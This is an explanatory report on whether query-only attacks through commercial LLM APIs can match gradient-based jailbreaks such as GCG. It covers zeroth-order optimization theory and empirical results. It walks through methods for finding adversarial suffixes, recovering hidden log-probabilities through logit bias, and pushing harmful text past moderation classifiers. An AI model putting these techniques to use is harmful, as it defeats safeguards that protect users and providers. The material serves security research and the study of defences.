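# Query-only optimization against language model APIs: can it reproduce gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning?

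## What does API access give an attacker, and what does it withhold?

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep those models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends a request over the internet and receives a response. A query is one request and its response. Query-only optimization means sending many queries, using each response to choose the next input, until an input produces the behavior the sender wants. A business might do this to find the wording that gets the most accurate answers, while an attacker might do it to get help that the provider has tried to stop the model from giving.

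An attacker with a copy of the model can work far more directly than one with only API access, because they can calculate which change to the input, or to the model itself, would bring them closer to their goal. How much of that advantage the second attacker can recover depends heavily on what the API's responses contain.

### Tokens, weights and gradients

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an older open model from Meta that appears in many attack experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each position in its answer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over every token u in the vocabulary, where z_v is the logit of v. The software then picks a token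 according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model writes that exact run one time in a hundred, and the three log-probabilities add up to about −4.6.

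The weights are the billions of numbers that determine which logits the model produces for a given input. Developers set them by training. They run an example through the model (a forward pass) and compute a loss, which measures how far the output is from the wanted one. They then work backwards to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjust all the weights a little to lower the loss. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on an already trained model, with new examples. The gradient can also be computed for the input while the weights are held fixed, to show which changes to the text would lower the loss.

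Before releasing a model, developers fine-tune it to decline harmful requests, which is called safety training. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) describes the result as a "safety feature" embedded in the model's parameters, or weights. Someone who can fine-tune those weights further can try to train the feature away. Providers often also add a safety classifier, a program separate from the model and often a smaller model itself, which reads the request, the answer or both and blocks what it scores as harmful. The classifier runs on the provider's servers, so it can't stop someone who has their own copy of the weights.

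A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help despite these barriers. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, distinguish prompt-level jailbreaks, which people or other models write in ordinary language, from token-level ones, where an algorithm searches over the tokens directly. A token-level search usually produces an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker appends to an otherwise unchanged request.

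### Levels of access

What an attacker can do with a search depends on how much of the model's computation is visible. From most to least:

| Access | What the attacker sees | What a search can use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole computation | Gradients, exact scores, and the power to change the model |
| All logits | A number for every vocabulary entry | An exact score for any token the attacker hopes to see next |
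| Top few log-probabilities | Numbers for the likeliest tokens only | A score, if the wanted token ranks high enough to appear |
| Text only | The answer | Whether the model complied, and how fully |
| Allowed or blocked | One bit | Whether the input got through |

The top row is white-box access, and the other four are levels of black-box access. In each successive row, the provider returns less of what the model computed, a restriction called output truncation.

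An attacker loses the most information when the API returns only text, with no log-probabilities. Suppose a change to the input raises the chance of a compliant opening a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. An attacker who can see all the logits sees the log-probability rise from −13.8 to −9.2 and knows to keep the change. An attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal both before and after the change. Even a list of the top few log-probabilities may not show the improvement, because the wanted token may still rank too low to be included.

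### What the commercial APIs return in late 2026

On paper, OpenAI's API gives callers fairly broad access. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main endpoints, a caller can get log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The caller can also set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that is added to a chosen token's logit before a token is sampled. At the extremes, this bans the chosen token or forces it.

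The same page warns that support differs by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability options whenever the model reasons before answering. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is therefore at the text-only level, while some cheaper models in the family can still return scores. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or say whether the reasoning models accept logit bias.

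Anthropic's Claude models return only text. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page for developers calling Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the settings that the interface ignores, and the log-probability field in the response is always empty. Two smaller restrictions also affect a search. The interface returns exactly one answer per query, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. An attacker comparing two inputs therefore has to allow for chance, because the model may refuse an input once and answer it the next time.

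Some APIs have let the caller write the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. This feature, called prefill, helps attackers because a model tends to continue a helpful answer that has already been started. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, prefilling returns an error on that model, as it did on Fable 5. Anthropic describes the API of the current Fable 5.2 as matching that of 5.1.

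The bottom row of the table comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude. According to its documentation, when Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker gets back an empty answer, a label marking the refusal, and a category. Because of the category, the response carries slightly more than one bit of information, but it doesn't show how close the request came to passing.

API access can also include fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the model without revealing its weights. This gives an attacker gradient-based training without white-box access, which would make much of the searching unnecessary. OpenAI is closing its service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option to do so on May 7, 2026, those that had not used a fine-tuned model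 in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers lose it on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the white-box reference

The standard attack for someone with access to a model's weights is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm for finding adversarial suffixes, so it serves as a baseline for judging what an attacker loses with only API access. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested GCG on open models of about seven billion weights.

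GCG needs a number to minimize. "The model gives harmful help" is not a number, so Zou and colleagues chose a stand-in: the probability that the answer begins with a short affirmative phrase restating the request. Write q for the request, s for the suffix and y₁ … y_M for the tokens of that target opening. The loss is

L(s) = −[log p(y₁ | q, s) + log p(y₂ | q, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_M | q, s, y₁ … y_{M−1})]

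which is the sum of log-probabilities from above with its sign flipped. For the run of three tokens in the earlier example it would be about 4.6, and it reaches zero when the model is certain to open as the attacker wants. The bet is that a model which has begun to comply will continue. Aiming at an opening has two advantages over aiming at a complete harmful answer: there are many acceptable answers, and an opening of the same form suits any request. Aiming at the first token alone would be too weak, since a suffix could get an agreeable first word by changing the subject.

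Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that a model can write the target opening and still refuse, or follow it with something harmless.

Each step of the search then has two parts. The first is a shortlist. The suffix has 20 tokens, and with Llama 2's vocabulary there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to swap a single one of them, too many to try. So the algorithm takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens. Inside the model every token is a vector, and as Xu and colleagues set out, the gradient gives a straight-line estimate of what a swap would do:

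L(e_v) ≈ L(e_i) + ∇L · (e_v − e_i)

where e_i is the vector of the present token and e_v that of its replacement. One backward pass yields this estimate for the entire vocabulary at all 20 positions. GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position, 5,120 swaps in all, under 1% of the field.

The second part tests some of the shortlisted swaps on the model, because the estimates are often wrong. A straight-line estimate is accurate for tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. GCG draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix, computes the true loss and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It then repeats both parts from that suffix, for 500 steps in total.

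With 512 trials at each of 500 steps, the attack evaluates the loss 256,000 times and computes 500 gradients. Zou and colleagues call the forward evaluations "by far the dominant computation". Even if a gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, a fair rule of thumb, gradients account for well under 1% of the total. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller batch of 128 for the same 500 steps, and also describes using gradients to propose swaps and the full loss to choose among them.

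Without the gradient, an attacker loses the shortlist but can still run the trials, provided that each one returns a score. Only experiments can show how well unguided or lightly guided proposals replace the shortlist, but some white-box results give some indication of how much the trials contribute. Zou and colleagues tested whether several methods could make a model output an exact harmful string. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, which use gradient descent over a continuous stand-in for the tokens, succeeded on none of the strings. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient as GCG and the same 512 trials per step but fixes in advance which position to change. It succeeded on 25% of the strings on Vicuna, an open chat model, and 3% on Llama 2, compared with 88% and 57% for GCG. Xiao and colleagues raised success on Llama 2 from 43.7% to 78.7% by dividing their 500 steps among ten short runs and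 four continuations, with a new rule for choosing among the results. All of these methods used gradients, so the results don't show that a search does well without them, but they do show that two searches with the same gradient can have very different success rates.

The figure of 256,000 counts evaluations on the attacker's own hardware, where a single forward pass scores every token of the target opening. If an API gives log-probabilities only for tokens the model produces, the attacker may need more than one query to do the same, unless they can write the start of the answer. The figure also covers a suffix for only one request. To find a universal jailbreak, a single suffix that works across many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the loss over as many as 25 requests, bringing them in one at a time as the suffix began to work. This raises the maximum to 6.4 million evaluations.

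White-box attacks also fail on some requests. GCG, optimizing one suffix per request, succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 56% to Llama 2. Najmuldeen and Mousavi report 28% against the later Llama 3 8B after 150 steps. An attacker with only API access who matched that last result would still fail on most requests.

An attacker may also be able to skip the search on the target by optimizing suffixes on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses in the target's place. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then sent them to commercial APIs. At least one of a few suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were vulnerable partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If such transfer were dependable, nobody would need to optimize through an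 API, but later evidence is mixed, and transfer looks useful but unreliable. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* treats GCG suffixes as inherently transferable, even those found on one model with one request. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that GCG suffixes fail on many models, especially open ones trained on human preferences. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the improved suffixes from Llama 2 worked on 93% of requests to Mistral 7B and 7% to Gemma 7B, both open models.

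### Finding inputs and changing behavior

GCG changes only a 20-token suffix in one request and leaves the model's weights alone, so the model still refuses the same request without the suffix. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behavior appears on every request without a suffix. It can also give the model knowledge or skills that it lacked.

Two questions about an outsider who can only query the model call for different experiments. The first is whether queries can find the same inputs that a gradient search finds, and the second is whether they can produce the same changes in behavior as training.

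A universal jailbreak partly reproduces the effect of fine-tuning. The suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized on 25 requests to Llama 2 also worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search, so anyone who has it has something close to a Llama 2 that rarely refuses. But the attacker has to include the suffix in every query and get it past any classifier the provider runs, and it only elicits what the model could already do. Changing the weights without gradients is possible in principle, by testing many slightly altered copies of the model and moving toward the better ones, but the ordinary query interface provides no way to load and run altered weights.

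## How can queries stand in for a gradient, and at what price?

Someone who can see only a function's values can still estimate its gradient by changing the inputs slightly and comparing the outputs. Methods that use only values are called zeroth-order optimization. Their disadvantage is that a query returns a single number, while one backward pass through a model gives the rate of change for every input.

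Suppose an attacker wants to lower a loss f(x), where x is a list of d numbers and each query returns f at one chosen x. The list could hold the pixel values of an image or a soft prompt, which is a sequence of vectors that goes before a model's input and need not correspond to any words. The methods are easiest to understand for inputs like these, which can be changed by small amounts. Text is harder because a token can't be changed slightly.

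### Changing one number at a time

The oldest approach goes back to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1952, according to *Towards Gradient Free and Projection Free Stochastic Optimization* (2018). The attacker queries f(x), raises the i-th number by a small amount h, queries again, and computes

g_i = [f(x + h e_i) − f(x)] / h

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Doing this for every position takes d + 1 queries and yields an estimate of the whole gradient. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization*, bound its error at βh√d/2, where β is the fastest rate at which the gradient itself can change. Measuring on both sides of x costs 2d queries, and the error then shrinks with h² instead of h.

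Making h as small as possible is best only if the scores are exact. If each score can be off by η, dividing by h turns this into an error of up to 2η/h in each coordinate. The worst-case total, βh/2 + 2η/h, never falls below 2√(βη). With β = 1 and scores accurate to 0.0001, the attacker can't guarantee an error below 0.02 per coordinate, however many coordinates they measure. This kind of limit applies when an API rounds its scores or its scores fluctuate.

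### Moving in random directions

The attacker can also move all d numbers at once. They pick a random direction w of length 1, query on both sides of x, and compute

g = (d / 2ρ) [f(x + ρw) − f(x − ρw)] w

For small ρ, the bracket is about 2ρ times ∇f·w, the slope along w, so g is about d(∇f·w)w. The average of (∇f·w)w over all directions is ∇f/d, so the factor of d makes the average of g about ∇f. The exact average is the gradient of a smoothed version of f, in which the value at each point is replaced with the mean over a small ball around it. Kornowski and Shamir (2024) use this two-point estimator in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*.

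Two queries give an unbiased estimate whatever the dimension d. But a single estimate can only point along the random direction w, which is almost perpendicular to the gradient when d is large.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) arrive at nearly the same formula from another starting point. Instead of f itself, they improve the average of f over a cloud of random points θ centered on x. If π(θ|x) is the probability density of the cloud, then, as Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, set out,

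∇ₓ ∫ f(θ) π(θ|x) dθ = ∫ f(θ) π(θ|x) ∇ₓ log π(θ|x) dθ

The right-hand side is another average over the cloud, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. For points x + σε, where ε is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, ∇ log π equals ε/σ. A population of n points then gives

ĝ = (1/σn) Σ f(x + σε_i) ε_i

No step differentiates f, so f can even have jumps. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, draw the points in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, which turns the sum into an average of two-point estimates. Without the pairing, a loss of 4.6 that varies by 0.01 across the sampled points would multiply every random vector by about 4.6, and the noise would hide the useful variation.

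*Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) shows that directions drawn from a normal distribution and directions drawn from a sphere give equivalent errors after rescaling, so the choice between them hardly matters.

### Using only the ranking

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also draws a population, but it uses the scores only to rank the candidates. Each round, it draws candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C, where σ is the step size and the matrix C sets the distribution's shape. It sorts the candidates by loss and moves m to a weighted average of the best. It then stretches C along the directions of the successful steps, so that later candidates spread widely in directions where progress is possible and stay close to m in directions where the loss rises steeply. C has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which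 is 125,250 for d = 500 and about 1.3 billion for d = 51,200. For large problems, people keep only the diagonal of C or search a smaller space.

Random search is even simpler. It tries a random change with one query and keeps the change only if the loss falls. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) trace the method to Rastrigin in 1963 and prove that on a smooth function, with suitable random changes, the smallest expected gradient length along the run shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T trials.

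Both methods need to know only which of two inputs did better, not by how much, so an attacker could run them with a judge that ranks answers without producing calibrated scores. Noise increases the number of queries each comparison needs. Averaging n noisy readings reduces the error by a factor of √n, so telling apart two inputs whose scores differ by a tenth of the noise takes on the order of a hundred readings of each.

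### Why dimension costs queries

How close does an average over N random directions come to the true gradient? Scale the problem so that the gradient has length 1, and let each ε_i be a list of standard normal numbers. The averaged estimate is (1/N) Σ (∇f·ε_i) ε_i. Its component along the gradient is 1 on average. In each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions its average is 0, but chance leaves a component with variance 1/N, and the squares of these components add up to about d/N. The estimate's length is therefore about √(1 + d/N), and the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is

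cos ≈ 1/√(1 + d/N) = √(N/(N + d))

A soft prompt of 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each has d = 51,200. With N = 20 directions, or 40 queries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is √(20/51,220), about 0.02. With d = 500, it is √(20/520), about 0.2. A small step along the estimate therefore lowers the loss about 2% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient for the full soft prompt, and about 20% as much when d = 500. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes d/3 directions, which is about 17,000 for the full soft prompt and 167 when d = 500.

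Black-box prompt tuning searches only a random 500-dimensional slice of the 51,200-dimensional space. The slice contains only about √(500/51,200), or a tenth, of the full gradient's length, so a cosine of 0.2 within the slice becomes 0.2 × 0.1 against the full gradient, which is 0.02 again. Searching the slice helps only if it happens to contain good solutions.

Changing N doesn't reduce the total number of queries much either. On a smooth function, the best possible step in a given direction lowers the loss in proportion to cos² of the angle between that direction and the gradient, which here is N/(N + d). The attacker therefore needs (N + d)/N times as many steps as someone with the gradient. Each step samples N directions, so the attacker needs N + d directions to match one gradient step. With d = 51,200, sampling one direction per step or a thousand gives nearly the same total. Kornowski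 and Shamir get the same d + N in their bound on total queries. A larger N does save time, because the queries within a step can run in parallel.

Better-chosen directions can help if the attacker has some idea where the gradient points. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) reports that, in a 16-dimensional test, directions aligned with the gradient beat random ones when the gradient was known exactly. When the method had to estimate the alignment, it beat random directions on a quadratic function only with batches larger than 32, twice the dimension. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) argue that the estimators of the time were already optimal in a natural sense, and that further gains had to come from prior knowledge, such as the tendency of neighboring pixels to have similar gradients.

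### The proved limits

The calculation above covers only one family of methods. A lower bound is a stronger result because it shows that every algorithm in a broad class needs at least a certain number of queries on some function.

Theorists already knew that optimizing a smooth function with many valleys takes more queries as the dimension or the required accuracy rises. It was less clear that the two effects had to multiply, since an algorithm might learn the useful directions once and reuse them. Xia and Yuan (2026) proved that they do in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*. Their result covers randomized algorithms that may query anywhere, provided that the dimension d is large compared with 1/ε², where ε is the target accuracy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown something similar for algorithms confined to a ball in *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order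 Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls*.

Exact values looked like a possible loophole, because a real number with unlimited digits can encode any amount of information. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, three results from 2026 largely close it:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, assume only that the slope is bounded, and allow randomized algorithms.
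- *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of order d²/log d for deterministic algorithms, at an accuracy of order 1/√d.
- Wu and colleagues assume a smooth function, a deterministic algorithm that queries only within a ball, and moderate accuracy.

Noise increases the number of queries needed. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) showed that when every value carries fresh noise, the number of queries must grow with d², even for smooth, strongly convex functions (ones that curve upward in every direction). *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that with extra smoothness, of any fixed order β above 2, greater accuracy requires fewer additional queries, but the number still grows with d². An automated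 research system running on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work on that paper and on the one by Wu and colleagues.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. In the nonconvex rows, ε is the length of the gradient at the final point. In the other rows, ε is the difference between the final loss and the minimum loss.

| Function and feedback | With gradients | With values only | Lower bound from |
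|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, nonconvex; random samples of the loss | 1/ε⁴ | d/ε⁴ | Xia and Yuan |
| Smooth, nonconvex; exact values | 1/ε² | d/ε² | Xia and Yuan |
| Convex, bounded slope; exact values | min(d, 1/ε²) | d · min(d, 1/ε²) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Smooth, convex; exact values | 1/√ε | d/√ε | Wu and colleagues |
| Smooth, strongly convex; fresh noise | 1/ε | d²/ε² | Shamir |
| Strongly convex, smoothness β > 2; fresh noise | 1/ε | d²/ε^(β/(β−1)) | Zhang and colleagues |

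The first row also involves randomness, but its query count grows with d rather than d². The algorithm there can evaluate the same random sample at two points, so subtracting the results cancels much of the noise. With fresh noise in each query, nothing cancels, and dividing by a small distance magnifies the noise. An API that returns different scores for identical queries is closer to the fresh-noise case, where d² is about 2.6 billion for d = 51,200.

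### When most directions don't matter

All of these bounds concern the hardest function in a class, and a real loss may be much easier. To see how, take a single random direction ε and make the step −η(∇f·ε)ε. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Averaged over ε, the loss changes by about

−η|∇f|² + (η²/2) [ |∇f|² tr(H) + 2 ∇fᵀH∇f ]

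The first term is the gain from going downhill, the second is the loss from overshooting, and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. With the best choice of η, the guaranteed gain is L/(tr(H) + 2L) times that of a full gradient step, where L is the largest curvature. If every direction has curvature L, this fraction is 1/(d + 2), the usual penalty. If instead 10 directions have curvature 1 and the other 51,190 have curvature 0.0001, tr(H) is about 15, and the attacker needs about 17 steps for each gradient step instead of 51,202.

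The estimate still points almost entirely the wrong way in this example, but this does little harm because nearly all of the error lies in directions where the loss is close to flat. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions those are.

Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, build a theory on this. They define the effective dimension as

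ED_α = sup_x Σ σ_i(∇²f(x))^α

where σ_i is the i-th largest singular value of the Hessian (for a convex function, the i-th largest curvature) and α depends on the algorithm. With α = 1 this is the sum of curvatures from the example, at the worst point x. If the i-th curvature falls off faster than 1/i, the sum stays bounded however large d becomes. If it falls off exactly as 1/i, the sum grows with log d. For strongly convex quadratic functions, Yue and colleagues replace the usual dL in the query count with ED₁. A related assumption underlies the dimension-free theorem for MeZO, a way of fine-tuning language models without gradients.

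The theory has gaps. For general nonconvex functions, the bound of Yue and colleagues still contains a term proportional to d, though that term grows more slowly as the accuracy target tightens. Their examples of steeply falling curvature are a regression on images of handwritten digits and a three-layer network, both tiny by current standards. An attacker also can't inspect the Hessian of a model behind an API. Counting the queries that real attacks have needed gives more practical evidence.

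### What happened with image classifiers

Query-only optimization has been studied longest in attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker makes small changes to a picture until the model mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it is easier than a targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label.

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) estimated gradients by changing pixel values one at a time. Their largest target, Inception-v3, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colors, or 268,203 values. One full two-sided gradient would take 536,406 evaluations, and an attack might need hundreds of gradients. So they updated 128 values at a time, favored the pixels that seemed to matter most, and searched for a coarse 32 × 32 pattern, which they enlarged to cover the image. They warn that a small search space may contain no successful attack,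 and they expanded theirs when progress stalled. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues estimate that such attacks take millions of queries per image.

Using NES, Ilyas and colleagues reduced the average for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 to 24,780 queries, with a 99.2% success rate. That is less than a tenth of the number of pixel values, so the average attack took fewer queries than estimating a single gradient one coordinate at a time. The worst case evidently didn't apply, which is consistent with a low effective dimension. It also helped that the attacker only needed to change the label, which is a less demanding goal than finding a minimum.

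Attacks that received less feedback needed more queries. When Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top 10 of 1,000 class probabilities, they started with an image that already had the target label and moved it toward the original while keeping that label in the top 10. This took 104,342 queries on average, about four times as many as when they could see all the probabilities. Du and colleagues report that an earlier attack that saw only the label needed as many as 400,000 queries for one image, on a simple classifier of much smaller pictures. They got their own targeted attacks on Inception-v3 down to 1,701 queries by repeating a small pattern across a gray image, but they no longer required the result to look like a normal photograph.

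Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack then did well with plain random search, which changed square patches of the image and kept each change that lowered the loss. With a limit on how far any one pixel could change, its untargeted attacks took an average of 197 queries for Inception-v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. Attacks based on CMA-ES took 630, 270 and 219 in the same test. These figures aren't comparable with the 24,780 for targeted attacks. In another experiment on ResNet-50, scattered random changes took 401 queries on average, while square patches with a uniform sign per color took 73. Both versions used the same search rule, so the fivefold saving came entirely from which changes they tried.

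Random search also sometimes beat attacks that used real gradients. On a digit classifier whose training had made its gradients misleading, a standard white-box attack with 100 restarts cut accuracy to 59.8%. Square Attack, a random search that used 10,000 queries per image and no gradients, cut it to 16.7%.

### Why tokens are different

Gradient estimation relies on changing the input by a small step h, which isn't possible with discrete tokens. The effect of replacing one token also doesn't determine the effect of replacing another. Querying all 640,000 single-token swaps of a GCG suffix would cover only one step of the search.

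Random search still works on tokens, but it is slow for a different reason than on a smooth function. On a smooth function, a small enough random step lowers the loss about half the time, but only slightly. A random token swap can change the loss a great deal but usually raises it, so the difficulty is finding a swap that helps. If p is the share of random edits that lower the loss, the chance that the first success comes on trial k is (1 − p)^(k−1) p, and the average wait is 1/p queries. That is a hundred queries if one edit in a hundred helps, and ten thousand if one in ten thousand does. This assumes exact scores. When scores fluctuate, the attacker also has to repeat queries to avoid keeping edits that scored well only by chance.

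The dimension d doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer suffix or a larger vocabulary slows the search only if it makes helpful edits rarer. But p usually falls as the search goes on, because a better suffix is harder to improve. Fifty improvements at p = 10% take about 500 queries, while fifty more at p = 0.1% take 50,000. If no single swap helps, p is zero and the search is stuck unless it changes two tokens at once, and there are about 195 billion ways to do that.

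In these terms, the gradient in GCG is useful because it raises p. If swaps on GCG's shortlist lower the loss ten times as often as random swaps, an attacker without the gradient needs about ten times as many queries for each improvement. A better source of proposals could reduce that factor, as the square patches did for images.

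## Does query-only search find jailbreaks as well as gradient search when the API returns scores?

When an API returns scores, an attacker can run the testing half of GCG unchanged and only needs another way to choose which token swaps to test. Several research groups have built such searches since 2023, and on some targets these searches matched or beat gradient search. But many of the best results came from searches that started with a prompt that already made a jailbreak more likely. Two comparisons from 2026 removed that advantage. Gradient search did much better in one, and the two methods did about equally well in the other.

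### A second model in place of the gradient

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) keeps GCG's two parts but draws up the shortlist with a surrogate model run on the attacker's own hardware. The attack keeps a list of the 128 best inputs found so far. At each step it makes 8,192 copies of the best one, each with one token changed at random. The surrogate computes the loss of every copy, and only the 32 with the lowest loss go to the target. A copy replaces the worst entry on the list if its loss on the target is lower. The surrogate only has to be better than chance at telling which swaps help, so its loss estimates can be inaccurate.

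The attack aimed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, output exact harmful strings from a set of 574, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. The surrogate was the open model Mistral 7B. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings with a budget of 10 cents per string, and on 86.0% with 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. Tests on open models used up to 256,000 loss evaluations per string, nearly 400 times the number of queries allowed on GPT-3.5, which implies a GPT-3.5 limit of roughly 650 scored inputs per string.

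Most failures came from long strings. The attack worked on 97.9% of strings no longer than the 20-token input. When Hayase and colleagues doubled the input to 40 tokens and raised the budget to $2, the attack also worked on all 39 of the longer strings that had failed, at an average cost of 41 cents each.

Getting the scores took a workaround. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, and the next token of a harmful string is rarely among them. So they used the logit bias setting to push the wanted token into the top five, read its inflated probability p_b, and recovered the true one:

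p = p_b / [e^b (1 − p_b) + p_b]

where b is the bias they had added. The best choice of b is about −log p, because p_b then comes out near one half, where rounding does little damage. They could guess p well from the previous input, which differed by a single token. But one bias setting rarely suits two positions, so a full score took about one request per token of the target string.

In March 2024 OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. A slower method still worked that May, at a much higher cost. The result is therefore out of date as an attack on OpenAI's models, but it still shows how a search behaves when scores are available.

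### Searching with no surrogate

Hayase and colleagues also tried an attack without the surrogate. At each step, this variant tries one random swap at every position in the suffix, then uses its remaining trials only at the position where the loss fell the most. GCG instead spreads its trials over the whole suffix.

On Vicuna 7B, this change halved the number of loss queries GCG needed when the attacker still had gradients. When the attack instead drew every replacement at random, without gradients, it still beat the original GCG by about 30%. These figures suggest that gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of only about 1.5, at least on this fairly weak model, which is far less than the factor of ten in the earlier illustration.

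They then ran the attack without a surrogate against OpenAI's moderation classifier, text-moderation-007. The classifier returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and the attack minimized the sum of these scores. To find one suffix that would work for any text, they optimized it on 20 harmful strings and tested it on the other 554.

- A 20-token suffix got 99.2% of the test strings through after 2,000 requests.
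- A 5-token suffix got 94.8% through after 40,000 requests.

Each request could hold 32 texts, so 2,000 requests could score up to 64,000. The baseline for the success rates is 34%, the share of the full set that passed the classifier with no suffix. Searching separately for each string took fewer scored texts. After 320, 20-token suffixes got 91% of strings past OpenAI's classifier and 87% past Llama Guard 7B, an open classifier from Meta.

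Classifiers are convenient targets for this kind of search because they return a score for every input, and an attack succeeds with any score below the threshold. OpenAI's classifier was also nearly free of noise. Its scores for the same text, sent 1,000 times, had a standard deviation of 0.0004.

### Random search on one log-probability

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) applies the random search behind Square Attack to language models. Each trial changes a few neighboring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix and sends one query. The attacker keeps the change if it raises the log-probability of an agreeable first word in the reply. Each request gets up to 10,000 trials and 10 restarts.

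Zou and colleagues had considered the first token alone too weak a target. It was enough here because the request sits inside a hand-written template that already specifies how the rest of the answer should go. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, but the template usually brought the target token into that list, so the search had a score to improve from its first query.

They also started the search for harder requests from a suffix they had found for an easy one, which they call self-transfer. The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

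| Target | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, general template | 0% | Little or no gain | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | Not reported | 100% |

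For comparison, the paper quotes a 54% attack success rate for GCG on Llama 2 7B. With self-transfer, most requests to Llama 3 8B took fewer than 200 trials, while GCG used 256,000 loss evaluations.

Suffixes of 60 tokens reached worse scores than suffixes of 25, and they often led the model to answer an unrelated question. Noise also made the search less effective, because GPT-4 Turbo returned visibly different log-probabilities for the same query, even with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. Noise was a smaller problem for Hayase and colleagues, whose losses varied by about 0.07 between identical queries, while the best and worst inputs on their list usually differed by 3 or more.

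All of these commercial models date from 2024 or earlier. The attack can't run directly on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no scores. It could in principle run on some of the cheaper GPT-6 models, but the 2024 figures are weak evidence of how well those models would resist it.

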